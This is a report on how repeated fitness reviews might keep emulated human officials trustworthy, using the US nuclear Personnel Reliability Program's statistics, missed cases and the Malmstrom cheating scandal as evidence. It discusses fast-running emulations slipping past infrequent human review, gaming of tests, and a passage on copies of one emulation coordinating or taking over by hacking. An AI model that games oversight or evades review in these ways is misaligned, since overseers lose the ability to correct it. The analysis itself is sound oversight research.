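# Repeated fitness review for emulated officials: lessons from personnel reliability programs

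## Emulated officials and the idea of repeated fitness review

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in software, in enough detail that the resulting emulation would think and act as that person would. An emulated official is an emulation that holds an office or another position of real power, for instance over a budget, a police force or a research laboratory. Nobody has built an emulation, but some writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect them to be built, and a few would like trusted people to be emulated and given important work. This raises the question of how other people could continue to trust the emulations. Governments partly address this problem for biological staff in dangerous jobs by checking each person's fitness before they start and repeatedly for as long as they serve.

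### What an emulation is, and how far the work has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The difference matters a good deal for an official, because the reason to appoint a particular person is her judgment in cases that nobody wrote down beforehand.

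Emulating an official would take scanning a brain, modeling it and running the model. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometers thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. (A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can make out the connections.) The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modeling turns each neuron in the diagram into a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing. Researchers tune the numbers until the model neurons fire like neurons recorded in living brains. Running the model means computing the equations forward in tiny time steps while a simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries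 out movements. An official might not need much of a body. The *Digital People FAQ* on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, describes a virtual office with a keyboard and a video link as enough for most remote work.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the fullest recent account of progress in brain emulation, which is still a long way from emulating an official. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and the figure for the worm *C. elegans* is about half. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and models built on the fly's wiring predict how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is one cubic millimeter of visual cortex. The largest piece from a human brain is about the same size. People have fully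 checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, and the whole brain has 86 billion. Models at human scale exist only as feasibility tests, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

In one of those feasibility tests, researchers at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, and the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and he allows another 20 to 50 years for error. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes one as likely a few decades away. Even then, the result would not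 be an emulated official, because Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many brains and preserve no individual's personality.

Another gap is that most present models keep their connections frozen. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a skeptical 2026 memo, a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form memories. The memo's critical uncertainty is the rules by which connections change over hours and days. If those rules were slightly wrong, the emulation would probably still be coherent, but its learning, emotional control and personality would diverge from the original person's, much as they change under chronic drug use. This is informed conjecture, since nobody has an emulation to try this on, but it suggests that a copy could pass every test on its first day and be a different person by the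 end of its first year.

### Why anyone would want emulations in power

The case for emulating trusted people comes mostly from worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that the space of possible values is enormous and that most large-scale rearrangements of the world would kill us. This makes it very hard to design a powerful AI whose goals would preserve human arrangements. An emulation starts with human values, and because people know roughly what humans are like, they could design many of the safety measures in advance.

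The other attraction of emulations is their speed. Salamon gives the example of an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that country had emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than biological ones, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design more careful safety measures. Their managers could also repeatedly start the same person from the same point, test her, and place her in a narrowly defined role.

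The argument needs emulations to arrive in time, run fast and stay trustworthy, and the 2026 memo disputes all three. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and thinks a human emulation would take about a year or more even after that, because work with tissue and cultured neurons cannot be sped up. The author also thinks emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed. The neurons' equations advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every processor must finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten millionths of a second, which is less time than the computation alone would need on the assumed hardware. One emulation would occupy some 20,000 high-end AI chips at about $40,000 an hour, making its work 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring the same person. The author thinks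 emulations would be useful mainly in a world that has agreed to stop AI development, and puts the chance that this happens and emulations are also useful at about 1%.

These numbers deserve some caution, since the author calls them rough and worked them out with heavy help from a language model. They also assume something like today's chips, whereas Salamon simply supposes that plenty of hardware will be available. A fivefold speed-up seems a reasonable guess for early emulations, and a thousandfold one seems a possibility that nobody has shown to be practical. The objection about trust does not depend on the hardware. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the author doubts that even a perfect copy of a good person would remain trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's, and adds that engineers can see more of what goes on inside a language model than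 anyone can see inside a human.

The circumstances are strange partly because emulated officials can be copied. Salamon herself warns that a clan of copies of one person could take over, by economic means or by hacking. Copies could easily coordinate, which is useful in a research team but alarming in a cabinet. Speed is attractive but also worrying, because a fast official can do a great deal between two meetings of her oversight committee.

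The isolation that people fear for emulated officials would result largely from how fast someone chooses to run them. In the Cold Takes scenario, digital people keep up friendships with biological people through email and video calls, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't do so at human speed. At a thousand times human speed, a remark that takes a biological friend ten seconds to say lasts nearly three hours for the emulation, and an hour's conversation lasts about six weeks. Such an official would in practice talk only to other emulations, perhaps mostly copies of herself, or to nobody. At five times human speed, the hour's conversation lasts five hours, which is tiresome but possible.

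### Speed, saved copies and drift

The speed factor, *k*, is how many units of time an emulation experiences per unit of calendar time. At *k* = 100, if a minister leaves her emulated deputy in charge for a two-day weekend, the deputy experiences 200 days in charge. The Fudan run had a *k* of 1/120.

A subjective year is a year as the emulation experiences it. At a speedup of *k* = 5, it takes 73 calendar days, so an official would experience a four-year term as 20 years. Whoever schedules the next review has to decide whether to measure the interval in subjective or calendar time.

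A saved state is a stored copy of an emulation at one moment, from which the emulation can run again. Suppose technicians save an emulated treasurer on the morning of her appointment. Five years later they could start that copy, and she would think it was still that morning. Salamon calls this "reboot from disk", and notes that a Big Brother could use it to keep a person's goals in whatever arrangement he liked. A saved state is therefore a safeguard against an official who goes bad, but it also gives whoever holds the disk a means of control.

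Drift is a change over time in a person's values, loyalty or stability that makes an earlier judgment of them out of date. A customs inspector who was honest when hired but takes bribes after ten years of debt and resentment has drifted, and hiring him may not have been a mistake. An emulated inspector could drift in the same way, or because the software's learning rules were slightly wrong. An examiner who saw only his conduct might have trouble telling which had happened.

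### Three ways to trust an office-holder

One way is to choose well once. A judge with life tenure passes a searching examination before her appointment, and afterwards the public relies largely on her character. For an emulation, choosing well would mean picking the right person to scan and then establishing that the copy is accurate. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) addresses the second task. It defines fidelity as how closely the model's behavior corresponds to that of the original individual or a typical brain, and it calls for legal and ethical standards that recommend a minimum set of tests. There is good reason for such tests, since a tracing program that misses connections could erase or distort memories, and many small simplifications in the model, each harmless alone, might add up.

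Fidelity tests are limited, however, when they compare the emulation with the original person. After 20 subjective years in office, the emulation should differ from the person who was scanned, as anyone would after that long, and the original may well have died in the scanning. By then a poor match would prove little about fitness, and a good match might even be a bad sign.

Another way is to limit the office. Fixed terms, second signatures, budgets that need a vote and courts that can undo a decision all work regardless of the office-holder's mental state. For emulations, the limits could also cover how fast an official may run and how many copies may exist. But limits bind good officials as tightly as bad ones, and they reduce the benefits of having emulated officials. A country that allows its emulated researchers to run only at human speed, for example, gives up the four thousand years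 of careful work they could have done by running faster.

The third approach, and the subject of this report, is to check the person repeatedly. The US Defense Department does this through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which certifies and continually evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, and the US government does something similar with people who hold security clearances. Of the three approaches, this is the one meant to detect drift. It does not replace the others, though, because review is worth little unless the office is already limited enough for a reviewer to remove an official found unfit.

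### How a review can go wrong

Alcohol testing of airline pilots can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a reliable person judged unreliable, such as a sober pilot who loses his job because mouthwash upset the breath test. A false negative is an unreliable person judged reliable, such as a heavy drinker who happened to be sober that morning. A stricter test will usually produce fewer false negatives and more false positives, and choosing sensibly between them requires some idea of how much harm each does.

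The base rate is the share of the people examined who really are unreliable. If only one pilot in a thousand drinks on duty, most of the pilots grounded by even a fairly good test will be sober, because sober pilots so greatly outnumber the others. Among a thousand human officials, a few will be unreliable, mostly for separate reasons. A thousand copies of one official would all share any flaw the original had when it was copied, so the base rate among them would start near 0% or near 100%, and a single false negative before copying would put a thousand unreliable officials in office at once.

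Gaming is behaving or reporting in a way that passes the review without having the qualities the review is meant to check for. A pilot who learns the alcohol testing schedule and stops drinking the night before is gaming the review. Erosion is the review program's loss of rigor over time, as when supervisors who used to watch each pilot take the test begin signing the forms in a batch on Fridays. It differs from drift, which happens in the people under review. Either drift or erosion can go on for years without changing the paperwork.

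It is unclear whether repeated review could keep an emulated official trustworthy, since years of that official's life might pass between two meetings with a human reviewer. No emulated official exists, so nobody can test the idea directly, and the evidence has to come from analogy with human programs. The records of those programs can show how many reliable people such reviews have removed, whom they have let through, how staff have gamed them and how long they have stayed rigorous. The analogy has some merit because an emulation would be a model of a human being and would presumably have human vanity, grudges and loyalties. It is weakest for experiences that no human official has had, such as working alongside a thousand copies of oneself or waiting what feels like three hours for a colleague to finish a sentence.

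## How the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program works and whom it removed, 1975 to 1990

By the 1950s the US armed forces worried that one of their own people might set off a nuclear weapon without orders. In 1957 and 1958 the Air Force put the problem to a committee of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) reports the committee's conclusion that good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that nobody could safeguard every act involving a nuclear weapon. By the end of the 1960s the Defense Department was running the Personnel Reliability Program, which by 1975 covered almost 120,000 people, from submarine crews to guards at storage sites.

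The program was one of several safeguards. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Even with an authorization code, launching a land-based missile took four officers in two separate control centers, and the crew of any other center in the squadron could block the launch. But submarine missiles had no electronic locks, and Abrams, a physician at Stanford, pointed out that the Navy therefore could not have stopped a determined crew from firing them. The Navy replied that at least 30 people aboard would have to cooperate, though others thought fewer would be enough. Preventing an unauthorized submarine launch therefore depended heavily on choosing the crew well and monitoring them afterwards.

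### Certifying a technician

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which the department amended in 2022. The services add their own instructions. The Department of the Navy (2016) issued one, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) replaced a 2018 manual.

Suppose the Navy wants to send a petty officer named Reed to one of its strategic weapons facilities, where she will replace parts that wear out in nuclear weapons. Her post is a critical position because she will have access to the weapons and enough technical knowledge to tamper with one unnoticed. Missile crews, bomber pilots and people who handle launch codes also hold critical positions. A crane operator who moves weapons without knowing how they work holds a controlled position, as do most armed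 guards. Clerks and cooks need no certification because they have no access to the weapons.

For a critical position, Reed needs eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. For a controlled position, eligibility for a Secret clearance is enough. If her investigation is still running, the certifying official, usually the unit commander, who decides whether someone is reliable enough for PRP duty, can certify her provisionally. Her access badge would then show her interim status, and she could not serve on a two-person team with another interim colleague.

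Next, medical staff with special training read Reed's medical, dental and mental health records. They refer anything doubtful to a competent medical authority, a clinician who advises the certifying official. The clinician examines Reed only if the records are inadequate, and Reed sees a mental health specialist only if there is some sign that she should. The certifying official reads her personnel file and any local information about her conduct. He then interviews her himself, and must do so separately from any routine orientation for newcomers. He explains the standards and tells her that she must report her own problems and respond to those she sees in colleagues. She also becomes subject to drug testing.

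The certifying official is looking for reliability, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) defines as a combination of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence and unquestioned loyalty to the United States. Reed must also have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The official has lists of worrying and mitigating facts about money, crime, drink, mental health and so on, and makes what the department calls an "overall common sense judgment" rather than calculating a score. Unpaid debts would count against Reed, for example, but less if a medical emergency caused them and she had begun to repay.

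### Keeping and losing certification

After certification, Reed enters continuing evaluation, which means ongoing observation and reporting for as long as she holds the post. The program has no annual examination of the whole person. Every five years she has a new background investigation for her clearance, called a periodic reinvestigation. Between reinvestigations, the certifying official relies on his own observations, drug tests, medical staff, and reports from other people.

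The Navy's instruction requires Reed to tell him about anything that might affect her own performance, including an arrest, and to tell doctors and dentists that she is in the program before they treat her. She must also report any behavior that raises a question about a colleague's reliability, and failing to do so may cast doubt on her own. She goes through a new screening if she moves between a critical and a controlled position, if a transfer gives her both a new certifying official and a new reviewing official above him, or if she returns from 30 days or more of temporary duty elsewhere.

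Commanding officers get a lighter review than others in the program, though their job most resembles the emulated official's. A senior officer certifies them before they take command, and after that their superiors evaluate them through the Navy's normal fitness reports.

If something goes wrong, the certifying official can suspend Reed, which takes her off nuclear duty without starting to revoke her certification. He might do this while she takes a sedative after a death in the family. A suspension lasts up to three months, and he can extend it in three-month steps to a year. He must suspend her for any suspected suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is done, and he must at least suspend her after an alcohol-related incident.

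A certifying official who decertifies someone has 15 working days after his decision to give her the reasons in writing. The reviewing official then has 15 working days to rule on the case, and if he agrees, the decision goes on her permanent record. Decertification is mandatory for drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, failure in a prescribed alcohol treatment program, a revoked clearance, or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. It is also mandatory if the certifying official loses confidence in the person, which is a matter of his own judgment.

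Under Defense Department policy, decertification is not a punishment and need not count against anyone's fitness for other work. But it would end the job Reed trained for. A technician who is drinking too much or sleeping badly therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even though the program depends heavily on her speaking up.

A decertified person can return to the program if the reason for her removal no longer exists. Her certifying or reviewing official must request this, the head of the service or agency must approve it, and she must repeat initial screening. If she was removed for alcohol use disorder, she must first complete treatment and a year of strict aftercare, and then receive a favorable psychological evaluation.

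### People the commander cannot watch

All of this assumes that the certifying official sees Reed regularly. The department defines a certifying official as someone with enough personal contact with his people to evaluate them continually. Some people in the program work where he cannot do that. For those "not under routine observation", the manual requires him to reach an equivalent level of confidence by other means and to submit a plan fitted to the individual. An official of at least one-star rank or its civilian equivalent approves each exception, and the Pentagon's nuclear office reviews all of them every year.

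The suggested methods are extra interviews, more drug tests, periodic reviews of medical records, checks of criminal and credit history, and calls to former supervisors or, for reservists, civilian employers. The department wants the certifying official to use similar methods to cover any past period when nobody evaluated the person. The Navy goes further and refuses to certify anyone who does not meet the requirements for routine observation.

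The department does not define how much confidence is equivalent or how anyone would measure it. With the substitutes, the commander also relies on what other people have observed in the meantime. A reservist's employer has watched him work, his bank has records of whether he pays his debts, and the police have records of any arrests.

An emulated official running much faster than her reviewers would fall under this rule almost all the time. At a speed factor of *k* = 100, she would experience the 30 days that trigger a Navy rescreening in just over seven hours of her reviewers' time. Unless other fast emulations had watched her and were willing to report honestly, an interview after the gap might be the only human source on the department's list still available. In such a case, the Navy would keep her out of the job.

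### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy runs a similar scheme, the Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear explosives, guard or transport large quantities of weapons-usable material, or know the weak points in its protection. The main difference is that it requires recertification every 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews the employee, a physician does a medical assessment, a psychologist conducts a semi-structured interview, and a security specialist reviews the file. The employee takes a written psychological test at the start and every third year afterwards, and at least one unannounced drug test and one alcohol test every 12 months. A supervisor with credible evidence of unreliability must take the person off the work immediately and give written reasons within 24 hours, but the removal does not by itself affect pay. Anyone who loses certification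 can ask for a hearing, with witnesses and a lawyer.

In 1986 Abrams recommended that the military program adopt something closer to what most people would imagine by repeated fitness review. He proposed an examination of every candidate by a physician, standardized psychological tests, and scheduled evaluations by outside psychiatrists, since commanders may be under the same stresses as the people they are judging. France had adopted some of these measures. Its nuclear personnel took a written psychological test and were re-examined twice a year, according to Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. The American military still relies mainly on records and daily contact with personnel.

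### Removals from 1975 to 1990

Every year the services report how many people are in the program and how many they have decertified. Abrams obtained the figures for 16 years, and the table gives some of them.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3 |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0 |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9 |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6 |
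| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6 |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9 |

The program shrank by almost half, probably because the services had fewer weapons, stored them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automatic alarms. It has kept shrinking since. The Air Force had about 53,000 people in the program around the end of 1984 and 12,000 in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*.

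Abrams's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990 add up to 66,133 decertifications, as do his figures by cause, so the total of 66,503 printed in his paper is almost certainly a slip. Drug abuse was the largest cause, with 19,863 removals, or 30 percent. Mental, physical or character traits that would make someone unreliable accounted for 20 percent, courts-martial and similar trouble with the law for 16, poor attitude for 15, alcohol for 11 and negligence for 8.

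Abrams favors drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981 as the explanation for the falling rate of removals. Surveys give this some support. The share of service members aged 18 to 25 who had used drugs in the previous month fell from nearly 40 percent in a 1980 survey to about 14 percent in a 1985 one. Abrams also considers that initial screening might have improved or that monitoring might have become lax, but he knows of no evidence of lax monitoring.

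Drug testing can't be the whole explanation, though. Abrams reports that the share of removals for psychiatric or behavioral problems rose from about 24 percent in 1975 to 27 percent in 1990. But total removals fell from 5,128 to 1,900, so removals for these problems fell from about 1,230, or 10 in every thousand people in the program, to about 510, or fewer than 8 in every thousand. The rate dropped by about a quarter even though the rules had made such removals easier. By 1991 a commander could disqualify someone for aberrant behavior without the medical opinion he once needed. Better screening might explain the decline, or commanders might have been looking less hard.

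Abrams also calculated in his 1986 chapter that, at the 1975 to 1984 rates, about 18 percent of people would lose their certification over four years of service. If the 1990 rate of 2.9 percent held through the 20 subjective years of a four-year term at *k* = 5, about 44 percent of emulated officials would lose certification. Two-fifths of the removals were for drugs or alcohol, which presumably need not be a problem for emulated officials, and excluding them lowers the figure to about 29 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, because people who are going to fail may tend to do so early. Even so, a government that applied the program's standards over a subjective career should probably expect to remove many officials, rightly or wrongly.

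### Did 1,900 removals mean 1,900 unstable people?

The 1990 figures count 1,900 people removed over the year. Abrams concludes from them that there were on average at least 1,900 unstable individuals in the nuclear weapons forces at any one time, but this follows only if those removed had served while unreliable for an average of at least a year.

By the same arithmetic, the number of unreliable people in the force on a typical day who would eventually be caught equals the yearly removals times the average delay, in years, between a person's becoming unreliable and his removal. If the delay averaged a month, there were about 160 such people. If it averaged three years, there were 5,700. Nobody has published the average, and delays probably varied a great deal. A drug test might catch a new user within weeks, while a slow decline into drinking might go unnoticed for years.

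The claim also assumes that everyone removed was unstable, but only about 510 of the 1,900 lost certification for psychiatric or behavioral problems. Some of those removed may have been reliable. A sailor with a poor attitude, for example, may simply have hated the job. The count also leaves out unreliable people whom the program never caught, and there may have been many. The true number of unreliable people could have been well below 1,900 or far above it, and there is no way to tell which from the statistics. Abrams is still surely right that some unreliable people were always in the force.

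### Why a removal rate cannot measure errors

To see how little the rate reveals, let *b* be the base rate of unreliable people in the program. Let *s* be the share of those people whom the program removes in a year, and *f* the share of reliable people whom it removes by mistake. The removal rate *R* is then

*R* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The published figures include only *R*, which was 2.9 percent in 1990, so the equation's three unknowns can't be determined. Here are three hypothetical programs of 66,510 people, each of which removes 1,900 in a year.

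| | Unreliable people | Caught | Missed | Reliable people removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect program | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind program | 10,000 | 1,900 | 8,100 | 0 |
| Harsh program | 400 | 300 | 100 | 1,600 |

An inspector with only the annual report could not tell these programs apart. A trend would not help much either, because the rate could fall if people became more reliable or if commanders became more careless or lenient.

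To measure the program's errors, examiners with no stake in the unit could re-examine a random sample of certified people and another of people who had lost certification, without knowing which were which. Abrams found no independent evaluation of the program in 1986 and could not tell whether the military had ever done one. False positives are especially hard to study, because people removed from nuclear duty cannot show that they would have done it well. Unfit people the program missed are sometimes discovered through other investigations or a disaster.

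### Evidence of misses

Of the service members surveyed in 1980, 27 percent had used drugs in the previous 30 days. That year the reliability program removed 4.7 percent of its people for all causes combined. People in the program had gone through extra screening, and a commander could overlook a little experimental marijuana use. But unless people in the program used drugs far less than other service members, most of the users among them must have kept their certification.

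Congressional investigators found that in one Army nuclear missile battalion, a husband and wife who ran a marijuana business had indicated that 125 others in the unit were users. Of these, 23 were in the reliability program and stayed in it because nobody had hard evidence against them. The investigators also found that at another Army missile site, a company commander ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program for three months because he knew he was unlikely to get certified replacements for anyone he lost. He acted only after some of his soldiers were arrested.

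In 1969, an Air Force major had also kept three men on nuclear security work after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems. One of them allegedly lost control while carrying a loaded carbine. The major testified that he had kept the men because he was short of people. A commander who decides whether to remove someone also has to fill the shift afterward, which gives him a reason to keep people who are unfit. A government that relied on a few emulated officials for work nobody else could do would be under the same pressure.

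The program's most serious failure in this period was not detecting John Walker, a Navy petty officer and communications specialist on a missile submarine. He was certified under the program, and his spy ring sold classified documents to the Soviet Union from 1968 on.

Submarine work itself seemed to make people ill. Abrams's 1986 chapter cites a 1967 study in which 3.8 percent of nuclear submarine crew members were sent for psychiatric consultation. About half of these, or 1.9 percent of all crew members on the only reading that fits the other figures, had disorders too serious for them to return to submarines. Eight percent of those referred were psychotic, or about three in every thousand crew members. Another study found that up to 5 percent of men on two-month patrols needed treatment for psychological problems, ranging from minor anxiety to acute psychosis.

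Those figures alone don't show whether screening let unstable men aboard or the men became unstable later. From 1968 to 1973, submarine crews had twice the rate of neuropsychiatric illness of surface crews who had gone through the same health screening, so the difference probably came from something about submarine life. The men worked six hours on and twelve off, an 18-hour cycle to which the body clock cannot adjust, and were cut off from their families for two or three months at a time. This looks like drift, which even a very good examination before they sailed would not have prevented. Two psychiatric writers of the time had noted that the most potentially dangerous situations in the Navy involved people who seemed perfectly healthy when first assigned. An emulated official who spent long stretches of subjective time cut off from everyone she knew might be at a similar risk.

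### The Bangor cases

Cases the program had missed at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State became public in 1989 and 1990. About 5,000 servicemen worked there, and the 1,024 certified under the program were responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons, most of them aboard Trident submarines.

On January 14, 1989, an 18-year-old Marine, Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, shot himself in a guard tower at the base's weapons facility. For several weeks he had been talking about killing himself. He had pierced his arms with a needle and thread, and he claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. Other Marines knew but did not report it. Abrams writes that Jelly would have lost his certification if they had.

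On July 1, Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement. He was one of the men who would have carried out an order to fire the submarine's 24 missiles. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with his screening. A month later police arrested Commander William Pawlyk, who had stabbed a man and a woman to death. By then Pawlyk was running a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon, but he had served five years on a nuclear submarine and held a command at Bangor.

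On January 15, 1990, Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old fire-control technician on the *Michigan*, shot and killed two fellow crew members in their living quarters. He then grabbed a pistol from a pawnshop clerk, killed her with it, badly wounded her brother, fled to a motel and shot himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this official account and claimed that Drizpaul had himself been murdered. The Navy's investigation found that people had known Drizpaul to drink heavily and carry an unregistered handgun, and that he had claimed to be a trained assassin. None of this had reached his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, called it a "significant lapse in security".

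All four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing that might have led to their decertification. If Bangor removed people at roughly the national rate, it decertified about 30 others that year. Its program may have looked active and effective in the annual report, which didn't count people the program should have removed but hadn't.

Jelly and Drizpaul gave warnings that the people around them noticed, so a working system of peer reporting might well have caught both. The rules already required such reports, but loyalty to a shipmate or reluctance to get involved can easily keep people from making them. Abrams mentions no warning signs for Metcalf or Pawlyk, however, and perhaps no review would have identified them. Four dramatic cases at one base are also weak evidence of how common such misses were elsewhere, and none of the men misused a nuclear weapon.

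The base commander ordered a review of the program at Bangor, and the Chief of Naval Operations ordered one for the whole Navy. Abrams doubted that fundamental changes would follow. He was largely right on the points he cared about most, even after the Air Force rewrote its manual in 2014. The Defense Department's current rules still do not require a physician to examine every candidate, and they include no standard psychological test. They do require a commander to suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior, but in Jelly's case that would have helped only if one of the other Marines had told the commander.

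## Cheating, drug use and paperwork in the nuclear missile force, 2007 to 2018

After the Cold War the Air Force moved its nuclear bombers into a command mostly concerned with fighters, and eventually its missiles into one mostly concerned with space. Expert panels warned the Pentagon for at least a decade that senior leaders were giving nuclear work less attention. Three scandals followed at bases where the reliability program was running. The program's annual figures showed no sign of trouble, and all three scandals were discovered by other means.

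### Six warheads flown by mistake

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. The crew thought they were carrying twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a rack, or pylon, under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), munitions staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed the warheads from that pylon's missiles.

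Four groups should have caught the error. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every missile first, which takes about 45 minutes, but over the years crews had saved time by hooking up the trailer during the check. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the bomber's crew should then each have checked again. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the bomber's crew inspected only one of the two pylons, the one without warheads. The weapons then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, until the crew who came to tow them away followed the procedure and found the warheads.

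The four checks were not independent, because all four crews believed that the missiles were harmless and each could assume that the crew before it had looked. If the checks had been independent and each had failed one time in a hundred, all four would have failed together one time in a hundred million. Four checks by copies of a single emulated official would probably be even less independent.

Other precautions had weakened too. Crews had once put placards on several sides of any pylon without warheads and a ring of orange cones around it. By 2007 the custom at Minot was to place a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands. Some crew members did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

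The reliability program could hardly have prevented this incident. It examines people one at a time for problems such as drinking, debt and illness, whereas the Defense Science Board traced the incident to procedures and attitudes that had been declining for more than a decade. An airman who took the same shortcuts as everyone else would have seemed normal to his commander. Afterward, the Air Force withdrew reliability certification from about 65 airmen. In that year's statistics, they would presumably have looked like unreliable people whom the program had found.

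Inspectors had also missed the problem. Some nuclear readiness inspections required a wing to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's investigation, told senators in February 2008 that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

### More inspections

The Air Force responded with far more inspections. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, citing the board's follow-up study, reports that by 2011 inspections had become so frequent that units had no time to fix the faults inspectors found. At some small American units in Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors would examine fewer than 150 people. Some Air Force leaders wanted to continue these inspections until they had restored a culture of zero defects, which Kristensen doubts ever existed.

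Welch returned to the subject when he and the retired admiral John Harvey led an independent review for the Department of Defense (2014). The reviewers found that an inspection team could have 90 members at an American wing and 150 in Europe. A whole wing could fail because one airman had a bad day in front of one strict inspector. The reviewers also found that units had begun to describe their daily work in terms of what inspectors looked at.

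More inspections did not bring more knowledge of what the missile crews were doing. In April 2013 an outside review praised the force's professionalism and listed many improvements since Minot, though the reliability program was still too bureaucratic. PBS noted that the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot that same month. Another missile base failed an inspection in August.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

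In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which has 150 nuclear missiles, had cheated on their proficiency tests. Investigators had been looking into drug possession by airmen at several bases when they found test answers in text messages on a launch officer's phone. The first count of troops involved, reported by The Washington Times (2014), was 34. By the end of January the Air Force had taken 92 of Malmstrom's roughly 190 launch officers off duty, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. PBS reported that nine mid-level commanders lost their posts and the base commander resigned.

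Almost half of Malmstrom's launch officers had therefore either done something that should have cast doubt on their certification or broken the program's rule on reporting colleagues. Peer reporting can catch a lone offender, but it is much less likely to work when the misconduct is normal, because the person who reports it stands out and will probably share an underground capsule the following week with someone he has reported.

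The officers cheated partly because the tests had become a means of getting ahead. The Department of Defense's independent reviewers found that crews sought high scores to become instructors, who served two alert tours a month instead of eight. Officers who hoped for promotion felt they needed 100 percent every time. Someone who knew the job well enough to score 95 might therefore still cheat, so a perfect score was weak evidence of competence and possibly weaker evidence of honesty.

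In Charleston, South Carolina, sailors who trained others to run nuclear reactors cheated in a similar way on an exam they needed for promotion to chief petty officer. Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, sailors told the reviewers that tests had become harder and more obscure because outside inspectors took a high pass rate to mean the tests weren't rigorous. The same thing could happen to a fitness review. If overseers judge fitness reviewers by how many people they fail, the reviewers will find reasons to fail people, and the officials under review will put more effort into passing than into being fit.

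### LSD at F.E. Warren

In May 2018 the Associated Press reported, from Air Force records, that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had bought, sold and used LSD. The drug ring went undetected for months, until investigators uncovered it in March 2016 after one of the airmen exposed it on social media. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. None was accused of using it on duty, but one admitted that he could not have responded to an emergency recall while under its influence.

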